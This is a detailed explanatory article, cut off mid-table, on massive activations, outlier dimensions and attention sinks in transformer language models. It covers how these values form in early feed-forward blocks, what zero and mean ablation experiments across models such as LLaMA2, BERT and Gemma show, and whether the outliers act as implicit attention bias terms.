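# Do outlier activations in language models do useful work that is lost when they are suppressed?

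## What are massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks?

Outlier activations are numbers inside a language model that are far larger than the numbers around them, sometimes thousands of times larger. Many transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, develop them during training. The term covers both *massive activations*, which are single huge values at a very few tokens, and *outlier dimensions*, which are coordinates that stay large at most tokens. Massive activations usually occur with an *attention sink*, a token, most often the first, that draws a large share of the model's attention regardless of its meaning. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) still describes the causes and consequences of massive activations as not well understood.

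### The parts of a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, that vector is a list of 4,096 numbers, and each place in the list is a dimension. The vectors pass through 32 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block adds its output to the vector, and the running total for each token is the *residual stream*. An activation here means one number in that stream. Since blocks only add, a large number that enters early stays until a later block adds its negative.

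Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention block contains several heads (32 in LLaMA2-7B), and each head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier token. Later tokens are out of bounds. This gives one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

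weightᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / (sum of exp(score) over all visible tokens)

The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The weights are positive and add up to one, so a head cannot give zero attention to every token. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is one.

The feed-forward block processes each token on its own. In LLaMA-type models, it multiplies the token's vector separately by two weight matrices and passes the first result through the SiLU function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. It then multiplies the two results entry by entry, and a third matrix maps the product back to the size of the residual stream. Because of the entry-by-entry multiplication, the output can grow with the square of the input.

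Before a block reads a vector, a normalization step rescales it. The usual step is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size:

RMSNorm(x)ⱼ = wⱼ · xⱼ / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

Here n is the number of dimensions and wⱼ is a learned weight for dimension j (in practice, a tiny constant under the root prevents division by zero). Most current models use the *pre-norm* design, in which each block takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input but the stream itself is not normalized. This design does not cap the size of the numbers in the stream.

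### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named massive activations and loosely defined them as activations whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median of their hidden state (the contents of the residual stream at one depth). In a LLaMA2-7B hidden state, they found magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477 against a median of 0.2. They did not count the fifth-largest value, 157, which is less than 800 times the median. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at one layer of this model, and at most four of them are massive.

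All of them lie in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and they occur only at the first token and at the first period or line break. Over 100 text sequences the two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 per cent in each case. They appear abruptly at the output of the second layer and hold almost the same value until layer 30. Other models follow the same pattern with different details:

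| Model | Dimensions | Tokens | Largest magnitude | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | first token; first period or line break | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | first token only | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | first token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

The two thresholds suit large models better than small ones. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) followed the Pythia models through training, using snapshots published by the developers. The models start without massive activations and acquire them as they train. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the largest value ends up at 3,200 times the median. In the 14-million-parameter model, the ratio is only 83 and the peak stays below 100, yet the same sharp spike stands out from the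 other activations. A claim that a model has "no massive activations" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the size of the largest remaining value.

### Outlier dimensions

Two years before massive activations were named, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found a different kind of outlier while trying to store models in 8-bit numbers. They count a dimension as an outlier if its values reach a magnitude of 6.0 in at least 25 per cent of layers and at 6 per cent or more of the token positions. This size threshold is far lower than the one for massive activations, but the large values have to recur. A model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 such values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all within six dimensions.

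Outlier dimensions seemed to spread suddenly as models grew. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rose from 65 to 100 per cent and the share of affected positions from 35 to 75 per cent. Dettmers and colleagues then plotted the same data against perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, and found a smooth curve instead of a jump. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so this suggests that the spread of outlier dimensions is related to how well a model predicts and not simply to its size.

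In LLaMA2, massive activations occur outside these outlier dimensions. Mingjie Sun and colleagues applied a slightly stricter version of the 2022 criterion and found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which contained massive activations.

That separation does not hold in every model. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports massive activations above 1,000 at the first token in dimensions 1806 and 1423 of Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Dimension 1423 is also large at most other tokens, so it is also an outlier dimension, which the paper calls a "residual sink". The paper reports dimension 1806 only as massive.

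The same comparison includes models that have outlier dimensions but no massive activations. One is Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, multiplying the attention output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. Its largest activation is 38.5, far too small to count as massive, but dimension 1572 is still much larger than the other dimensions at every token. Another is GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI with trained sinks built into its attention. An experiment on one kind of outlier is therefore weak evidence about the other, even in models where they share a coordinate.

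### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They found that heads throughout LLaMA2-7B, except in the bottom two layers, put heavy weight on the first token, even when it was irrelevant to the text being predicted. They attributed this to softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to one. A head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere, and the first tokens are the only ones that nearly every later token can attend to.

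An experiment with LLaMA2-13B tested whether the first tokens in a text matter because of their meaning or their position. The model read a 65,000-token book with a memory of about 1,000 tokens. Its perplexity was 5,158 when the memory held only the most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it also held the book's first four. Replacing those four with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, which is nearly as good, so most of the benefit came from having tokens at the start rather than from their meaning.

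### How a massive activation forms

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations block by block. (Mingjie Sun led the 2024 paper.) LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. The first token's vector has an ordinary size through the first three blocks. Block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, adds very large values in a few dimensions. The blocks after it typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller in those dimensions, so the residual stream carries the large values almost unchanged. Block 62 then adds nearly the same values with the opposite sign, which returns the vector to a normal range before the model makes its prediction.

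Block 4 can produce such values because it works as an amplifier for one particular direction. Suppose that SiLU passes its input through unchanged. Each unit inside the feed-forward block then computes a product of two dot products with the normalized input h, and every output dimension k is a weighted sum of such products. In matrix form that sum is hᵀSₖh, where the matrix Sₖ depends only on the block's weights. For the few dimensions that spike, Sₖ has one eigenvalue λₖ (the factor by which a matrix stretches a special direction, its eigenvector) that dwarfs all its others. The expression then shrinks to

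outputₖ ≈ λₖ · (s · h)²

where s is the eigenvector, with length one. If the input's component along s doubles, the output quadruples. Shangwen Sun and colleagues also found that the spiking dimensions share almost the same s. This explains why they spike together and why their sizes keep a nearly fixed ratio, which the eigenvalues set. A token whose vector points elsewhere gets almost nothing.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption about SiLU in six models. They found that it roughly holds only in LLaMA2-7B, where SiLU's inputs and outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 means the same direction). In Qwen2.5-1.5B the similarity is 0.23. They propose a simpler trigger, a single dimension of the block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is dimension 894, which in their example has a value of 8.8 for the first token,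 while every other dimension stays below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the block random vectors, it produced massive activations if they moved the largest number into dimension 894, but not if they moved it into dimension 0 or 1742.

Even with this correction, the output still grows with the square of the trigger value when that value is large, because SiLU then shuts off the units on its negative side and lets the others through almost unchanged. So the approximation is wrong in detail but right that an early block amplifies one narrow kind of input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar view from Qwen3-4B. It adds that the learned weights w in the RMSNorm just before the feed-forward block already enlarge the first token's vector, and the feed-forward block then does most of the amplifying.

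### Why the first token sets it off

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own normalized vector times a matrix that is the same in every text. According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, this matrix steers first tokens towards the direction s. They placed the entries of each model's vocabulary in first position, one at a time, and between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of them developed massive activations, though the same tokens rarely did so in later positions. Most of the exceptions in first position were rare characters whose vectors had barely moved from their starting values in training.

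Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, add a reason why the feed-forward blocks can tell the first token apart. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. If the value vectors all have length one and share a similarity α with a common axis, the expected squared length of an attention output is

α² + (1 − α²) · (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where the p's are the attention weights. For the first token the bracket equals 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens it equals 0.1. Measurements agree with the direction of the effect: in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B the average length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.73 at the fifth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth. Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment by Li and others in which cutting a token in mid-text off from everything before it was enough to turn that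 token into a sink.

Periods and line breaks end up the same way for a similar reason. In many heads in the early layers, they attend heavily to themselves, so they are nearly as isolated from other tokens as a first token is.

Mistral-7B is an exception because its attention sink depends on the special marker that opens every text. Peng and colleagues removed this marker and counted how often an attention head gave the first position more than 30 per cent of its attention. The rate fell from 87 to 2 per cent in Mistral, but only from 94 to 89 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. They suspect the cause is Mistral's training, in which each token could attend to only a limited window of recent text and the first position soon fell outside that window.

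### How normalization makes a stable key

Suppose a vector of 4,096 dimensions has one entry of 2,600, one of 1,500 and the rest near 0.2. Its root-mean-square size is about 46.9, and RMSNorm divides every entry by that number. If we ignore signs and the learned weights, the two large entries become 55 and 32, and the rest become about 0.004. In an ordinary vector whose entries are all near 0.2, each would become about 1. No entry can exceed the square root of the number of dimensions, here 64, after this division, so the block that reads the vector receives two moderate numbers and thousands of values close to zero.

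After normalization, almost nothing remains of what the other 4,094 entries held about the token's meaning. Two such tokens could have opposite signs in every small entry, and their vectors would still have a cosine similarity above 0.9999. Their massive activations can also differ in size, as long as the ratio within each pair is the same. The four massive activations listed for LLaMA2-7B appear to be two pairs from two tokens, with ratios of 1.69 and 1.68. If so, both pairs normalize to about 55 and 33, even though one pair is three times as large as the other.

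A head computes a token's key by multiplying this normalized vector by a matrix. Only two of the vector's entries are large enough to matter, so the key is always a mix of the same two rows of the matrix and hardly changes from one text to another. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that in heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the fixed key gets the highest attention score for almost any input.

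Mao and colleagues tested the link between massive activations and attention sinks in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The first token normally drew 89 per cent of the attention in the layer after the spike. When they overwrote that token's trigger dimension with a strongly negative number, the massive activations disappeared, but the token still drew about 46 per cent of the attention.

### Dependence and necessity

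Engineers would like to eliminate outliers because they make quantization (storing activations in few bits) less accurate. An 8-bit scale that has to reach 2,600 has steps of about 20, so a value of 0.2 rounds to zero. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model computes from its internals, would like attention maps to show which tokens matter, but sinks draw much of the attention to a few tokens that carry little meaning.

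A trained model may rely on its outliers even if an equally good model could be trained without them. Researchers test for reliance by changing the activations of a finished model and measuring the damage. When Mingjie Sun and colleagues set four values in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model broke down. Testing whether good models need outliers at all requires training new ones in which they do not form. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained several models with far smaller peaks and about the same perplexity. Both results can be true because LLaMA2-7B's weights developed with the outliers present, whereas a model that never had them can arrange its weights differently.

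## What happens when outliers are removed from a trained model?

Removing a handful of massive activations severely damages some trained language models and barely affects others. In a comparison of 17 models, six collapsed, three became much worse and eight changed little. A model that breaks down when its massive activations are set to zero can work normally when they are set to their average value instead.

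### Disabling outlier dimensions in BERT

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) provided early evidence from outlier dimensions in BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. Each BERT layer ends with LayerNorm, an older method similar to RMSNorm. Its last step multiplies each dimension by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Setting a dimension's weight and constant to zero makes that dimension zero at every token.

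In BERT-base, dimensions 308 and 381 had unusually large weights and constants in at least half of the layers. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both dimensions in all 12 layers, which changed 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. The prediction loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53, raising perplexity from about 10 to 93. Disabling two random dimensions instead gave a loss of 2.31. The loss rose more in RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, from 1.99 to 7.85.

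Part of the damage comes from losing the same dimension in layer after layer, not just from losing large parameters. When the researchers disabled the same number of parameters in BERT-base but chose the positions with the largest constants anywhere in the model, the loss rose only to 3.42.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the experiment with BERT models that they had fine-tuned (trained further on a single task). Removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent. The values in these dimensions correlated with how common a token is in the training data, and without them BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often. Its attention heads also stopped concentrating on punctuation and special tokens.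 That concentration resembles attention sinks.

To find out whether token frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text:

| Training text | MNLI accuracy | After disabling the most damaging outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| A separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
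| Many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The third model depends least on its outliers, as the frequency explanation predicts. It is also the weakest model, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for part of the difference. The first two models are almost equally accurate, yet one loses 13 points and the other 32, so a model's dependence on an outlier dimension is a poor indicator of how good the model is.

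### Zero and mean ablation in LLaMA2

Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran the corresponding test on massive activations. They overwrote the values at the layer where they first appear, which is layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B, then let the model continue as usual. They needed to do this only once per text because later layers mostly carry the values along in the residual stream. In the 13B model, this edit changed only two numbers per text, both at the first token.

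| Model | Massive activations | WikiText perplexity | Mean accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40 per cent on these multiple-choice tests, so the models did no better than guessing after their outliers were set to zero. As a control, Mingjie Sun and colleagues set the same number of activations of about median size to zero, and performance did not drop.

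For the mean ablation, the researchers replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 texts. The near-perfect scores show that the models make little use of the small differences between texts, which is why the researchers compare massive activations to fixed bias terms. But mean ablation leaves the outlier in place. The edited 13B model still has a value of about −1,278 at the first token, so its good performance doesn't show that it could work without an outlier.

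### Which models collapse?

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) applied the same two edits to a much wider range of models. One of its 18 models, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations to remove. The table shows WikiText perplexity for the other 17, with the special start-of-text marker included.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
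|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
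| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |

Mean ablation changed none of these scores by more than 0.02. Zero ablation harmed some models much more than others, though some of the milder losses still matter. For example, Gemma-2-9B's score worsened by 11 per cent, about the same as the gap between LLaMA2-13B and the smaller LLaMA2-7B. Falcon-2-11B lost more on books, where its score rose from 9.87 to 11.86, than on WikiText.

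Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models will collapse. Size does not predict it, since the 4B version of Gemma-3 was badly damaged while the smaller 1B and larger 12B versions were not. The type of feed-forward block is a better guide. Perplexity rose at least tenfold in eight of the 12 models whose blocks multiply two intermediate results, as LLaMA's do, but in only one of the five with simpler blocks. However, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B also use the multiplying type and suffered little damage.

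They noticed a weak tendency for removal to do more damage when the massive activations shoot up in the first few layers, stay nearly constant, and drop quickly at the end. LLaMA-2-7B follows this pattern, but Gemma-7B does not, because its largest values appear in the last layer. In Falcon-2-11B, the peak grows in several steps through the middle layers. Later layers may rebuild the peak after a single edit at the first step, so a low damage score could partly reflect incomplete removal.

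It is easy to blame the loss of massive activations for damage that has another cause. Without the opening marker, Gemma-2-9B develops no massive activations, and its perplexity is 123. With the marker present and the massive activations set to zero, its perplexity is only 7.09. Most of the damage in the first case must therefore come from something else, probably the loss of the marker itself.

### Stronger edits and earlier edits

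GPT-2 breaks under a stronger edit, although it looks safe in this comparison. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) picked out three dimensions with massive activations in each of GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B, and held them at zero or at their median throughout the model, at every token. Clamping three random dimensions in the same way raised the loss by at most 0.18.

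| Model | Loss before | Loss with massive dimensions clamped | Attention to the first token before | Attention with massive dimensions clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 54.7% | 55.0% |
| Pythia-410m | 3.4 | 9.2 | 64.0% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 14.1 | 67.5% | 4.9% |

In GPT-2, perplexity rose from 45 to about 4,000. The clamped Llama model did worse than guessing uniformly from its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 11.8. Li used only eight text sequences, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the results for massive and random dimensions is very large.

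Two differences could explain why GPT-2 still worked after the edit by Owen and colleagues but not after this one. Clamping throughout the model prevents later layers from restoring the values. It also erases everything these dimensions carry at ordinary tokens, so the damage may come from losing outlier dimensions as well as massive activations. The results of Kovaleva and colleagues for a larger GPT-2 fit the second explanation. Disabling one whole dimension raised that model's loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied its perplexity by more than 300.

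When the outlier dimensions were removed from Llama-3-8B, the attention sink almost disappeared and the freed attention spread widely over other tokens. In GPT-2 and Pythia the sink survived, but the models still broke down. Loss of the sink cannot explain their failure, so the outlier dimensions must matter to them in some other way.

Zeroing outliers at an earlier point can do much less damage. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) zeroed the large values inside the feed-forward block, before its last matrix maps them back to the residual stream. The WikiText perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 6.52 to 6.64. When they instead zeroed the massive activations at the block's output, it rose to about 71,800.

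Raman and colleagues conclude that most massive activations can be removed with almost no harm to the model, because the inner edit also keeps them out of the residual stream. This is hard to reconcile with their second result, in which removing the same values from the residual stream makes the model collapse. The explanation may be that the entries left inside the block still add up to a substantial peak. Measuring the residual stream after the inner edit would show whether this happens.

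They also replaced the massive activations at the output with the average of all the values in the same tensor, and Qwen2.5-7B collapsed again. The mean ablation in LLaMA2 instead gives each massive activation its own usual value. A constant works only if it is close to the value the later layers normally receive.

Fahradyan and colleagues used zero ablation to test whether massive activations protect a network against adversarial attacks, small input changes designed to alter its prediction. They argue that a very large activation keeps a vector far from the points where the network's units switch on or off, so a small change has less effect. They removed the four largest activations from a small GPT trained on Shakespeare. The share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 59 to 2 per cent, while removing random activations made little difference.

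The same edit cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 63 to 26 per cent. A badly damaged model may be easy to mislead for many reasons, so the experiment does not show that the activations' role is to make the model robust. Fahradyan and colleagues also include large values that occur at every token in this model, so their edit is closer to removing an outlier dimension.

### Weakening a sink and removing it

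Shi and colleagues found that a milder intervention can slightly improve a model. In the layers after massive activations emerge, they zeroed the dimensions of the first token's vector with the largest RMSNorm weights before the vector entered each attention block. In Qwen3-4B, this reduced the attention sink without eliminating it.

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way and added the mask only when they ran it, so the improvement did not require training with the mask. The model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 64.43 to 64.91 with 10 per cent of the dimensions masked, and was still 64.63 with 70 per cent masked. Masking all of them lowered it to 37.89.

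The gains are small and do not carry over to every model. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly lower on all five of its benchmarks when the researchers applied the mask without further training. Qwen3-8B improved on some tests and got worse on others.

The effect also depends on which dimensions the mask covers. On PIQA, a two-choice test of practical common sense, Qwen3-4B scored 80.3 per cent without a mask and 81.0 with the mask based on RMSNorm weights. Masking the dimensions with the largest activations lowered the score to 49.2, no better than guessing. The RMSNorm-based mask therefore probably leaves the massive activations largely intact and removes other parts of the first token's vector. If so, the experiment shows that this token can influence attention too strongly, but not that a model benefits from shrinking its massive activations.

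Randomly masking half of the dimensions was also harmful, with a score of 56.0. The mask probably covered some of the massive dimensions, so it is a poor test of whether losing any other information would be harmless.

Masking every dimension did far less damage when the model could adapt to it. Qwen3-4B averaged 62.24 when fine-tuned with the full mask, only about two points below the ordinary fine-tuned model. The massive activations remained in the residual stream, where the feed-forward blocks could still use them. The model had learned to work without the first token's usual input to attention, which had seemed indispensable when the researchers removed it without fine-tuning.

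### Does the damage prove that models need outliers?

LLaMA2's collapse does not show that every good language model must have massive activations. Setting an activation to zero removes its contribution, but it also changes the other activations through normalization.

In the earlier example of a vector with entries of 2,600 and 1,500, RMSNorm shrinks all the other entries from 0.2 to about 0.004. If the two large entries are set to zero, RMSNorm instead scales the others up to about 1, which is about 235 times their usual size. The next block then receives thousands of large values from a token that normally supplies two large entries and almost nothing else.

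Some of the damage may therefore come from these unfamiliar inputs and not from the loss of anything useful. Mean ablation avoids this problem because the normalized vector stays almost the same, but it also preserves whatever the massive activation does. Neither edit shows how well the model would work if it had never developed the outlier.

Removing an outlier can also disrupt how layers work together, because the later layers learned their weights with the outlier present. In LLaMA2-7B, one block normally cancels the massive activations by adding opposite values. If it still adds those values after the massive activations are removed, it will create new outliers.

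Experiments on BERT suggest that a model can largely adjust to losing its outlier dimensions if it is fine-tuned afterward. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two outlier dimensions after fine-tuning, scores on the GLUE collection of language tasks fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points. When they disabled the dimensions before fine-tuning, scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points.

Kovaleva and colleagues point out that even a BERT with random starting weights can learn the GLUE tasks fairly well, so recovery on GLUE does not prove that the model regained its general command of language. The small remaining losses might reflect either a real advantage of the outlier dimensions or too little training to replace them. Fine-tuning a model that developed outliers during pretraining cannot distinguish between these explanations.

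Findings from one model also do not hold for all models. Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B lose little when their massive activations are set to zero, and OLMo-2-7B has none by the usual definition. OLMo-2-7B has a WikiText perplexity of 5.76, lower than the 7.14 of OLMo-7B-0724. This shows that a capable model can lack massive activations, but not that removing them improves a model, because the two models differ in other ways.

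Ablation shows that some trained models depend on particular outliers. In LLaMA2-13B, two outlier activations at the first token have to stay near their usual values, but removing two activations of ordinary size does no harm. Anyone who compresses or edits that model has to preserve the two outliers or retrain the layers that rely on them.

Even if removing an outlier from a trained model does no harm, the outlier could have helped during training and stopped mattering once the weights were fixed.

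## Do massive activations serve as fixed bias terms?

Massive activations act as constants in several trained models, but the constant key they produce seems to matter more than the constant value. The key draws attention away from other tokens, which scales down their contribution to the head's output. The value is small, and small models trained with it fixed at zero perform just as well.

### What the claim says

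In a linear layer, y = Wx + b, the bias b is the same for every input x. Mingjie Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations give attention such a term, even though the architecture has no parameter for it. On their account, an early layer writes fixed values into the residual stream at a token that carries little meaning, and attention in later layers passes the resulting constant to other tokens.

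The researchers also suggest why the constant appears where it does. Every later token can attend to the first token, and overwriting a period loses little information. Massive activations may appear only after a few layers because the model first has to copy the token's own meaning elsewhere. The researchers did not test these conjectures.

The mean ablation results fit the claim, but mean ablation leaves the large values in place. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the large values and kept only their effect on attention in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*. They set the sink tokens to zero inside the feed-forward block that normally produces the massive activations. In each later layer, they inserted a stored key and value for those tokens, averaged over 64 texts. Near the end of the network, they restored the tokens' usual vectors.

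After this edit, LLaMA2-7B's perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.48, and its average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks stayed at 62.44 per cent. Mistral-7B lost about one point of accuracy. LLaMA2-7B's later layers therefore need the constant keys and values at the sink tokens, but not the massive activations that normally produce them.

### Splitting the attention output

A head's output for token k splits into two parts:

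outputₖ = (sum of pₖᵢ vᵢ over sink tokens) + (sum of pₖᵢ vᵢ over all other tokens)

Here pₖᵢ is token k's attention weight on token i, and vᵢ is token i's value vector. If sink tokens supply a bias, the first sum should be the same for every k.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues plotted both sums for LLaMA2-7B on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The sink tokens were "Summer" and the first period. The first sum looked nearly identical for all the tokens. They repeated the comparison with four other short texts at layers 3, 15 and 30, and within each layer the first sum also looked much the same across texts.

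The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites a numerical version of this test from a project called KVSink, which compared the first sum across tokens using cosine similarity and found high agreement in every head with a sink. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because cosine similarity ignores length. When a text has only one sink token, the first sum is always a multiple of the same value vector, so its direction is the same for every token.

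Its length can change, because it depends on how much attention each token gives to the sink. In LLaMA2-7B that share varies from about 20 to 95 per cent across heads and tokens, according to An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*. With a single sink token, the output can be written as

outputₖ = aₖ · v₁ + (1 − aₖ) · rₖ

where aₖ is the share of attention on the sink, v₁ is the sink's value vector, and rₖ is what the head would have produced from the other tokens alone. The sink has two effects. It adds a fixed vector in a varying amount, and it shrinks everything else by the factor 1 − aₖ. The word "bias" describes only the first effect.

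### Training with an explicit bias

If models form massive activations because they need a bias, a model with a built-in bias should not form them. To test this, Mingjie Sun and colleagues gave each attention head an extra key k′ and an extra value v′:

Attention(Q, K, V; k′, v′) = softmax(Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V; v′ᵀ]

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the dimension of each key. The model learns k′ and v′ in training. Together they work like an extra token that every position can attend to and whose key and value are the same for every input.

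The researchers trained three versions of GPT-2 on about two billion tokens each. The first was standard, the second had a learned sink token at the start of every text, and the third had the explicit key-value bias. All three reached the same validation score of 3.04 (the paper calls it perplexity, but a number this low is probably the loss). Only the version with the explicit bias formed no massive activations. Its largest activations grew gradually from layer to layer, and most of its attention went to k′, even in the first layer.

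Three other ways of adding a bias did not prevent massive activations:

- adding a learned constant v′ directly to the attention output
- adding an extra learned coordinate to the queries and keys
- using the formula above with k′ and v′ both fixed at zero

The first of these failures is a problem for the simplest form of the claim, because that model developed massive activations even though its attention output already had a constant term.

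### Repeating the test in a larger model

Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment with far more text, training GPT-2 on 50 billion tokens. The explicit bias again reduced the peaks. But throughout training, the model scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage.

The bias did not reduce the peak at all in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA-style model trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers also tried Target Variance Rescaling, which rescales the weights during training to keep their spread near a set level.

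| 1B model | Largest activation | Median | Mean score on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3 |
| Explicit key-value bias | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6 |
| Weight rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5 |
| Both | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0 |

With the explicit bias alone, the ratio of the largest value to the median fell from about 1,770 to 490, which is below the usual threshold for a massive activation. The ratio fell only because the median rose, so Owen and colleagues reasonably count this as a failure. The 0.7-point drop in the mean score is harder to interpret, because the model did worse on three tasks, better on three and the same on one. The largest loss was on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the score fell from 39.2 to 35.5.

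Weight rescaling accounts for most of the reduction in the last row. Adding the explicit bias to the rescaling reduced the peak further, from 235 to 158, but lowered task performance by half a point.

The attention patterns show that the 1B model still used an ordinary sink token, even though every head had an explicit bias. The extra key received much of the attention in layers 3 to 6, but in later layers the attention returned to the marker that opens each text.

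It is not clear why. The LLaMA design alone cannot be the reason, because the same remedy worked in the LLaMA-style models in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Those models had about 60 million parameters and were trained on five billion tokens. The 1B model was larger and was trained on 20 times as much text, and nobody has tested these differences separately.

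Different models may also form attention sinks in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced GPT-2's sink to the interaction of a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block's treatment of position information, and the structure of the key matrix. Models that lack any one of these parts still form sinks. A change that prevents massive activations in GPT-2 might therefore leave other models able to form sinks in another way.

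*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) still describes massive activations as implicit biases that do not form when a model has explicit ones. The 1B model's result shows that this claim is too general.

### Value bias, key bias or scale factor?

The explicit key-value bias changes several things at once, so its success in small models is compatible with three explanations:

- **Value bias:** the model needs a constant in its attention output. Adding a learned constant there should be enough to prevent massive activations.
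- **Key bias:** the model needs a fixed key that can absorb attention. An extra key should be enough, even if its value is zero.
- **Scale factor:** the model needs to turn a head's output up or down depending on the input. Multiplying the output by a learned, input-dependent factor should be enough, with no extra key or value.

To separate these effects, An and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-2. In the table, rₖ is ordinary attention over the tokens in the text, aₖ is the share of attention that goes to the extra key, and cₖ is a learned factor that depends on the input. The peaks are approximate because the paper gives them only in graphs.

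| Version | Attention output | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | rₖ | about 1,000 |
| Fixed bias | rₖ + v′ | about 800 |
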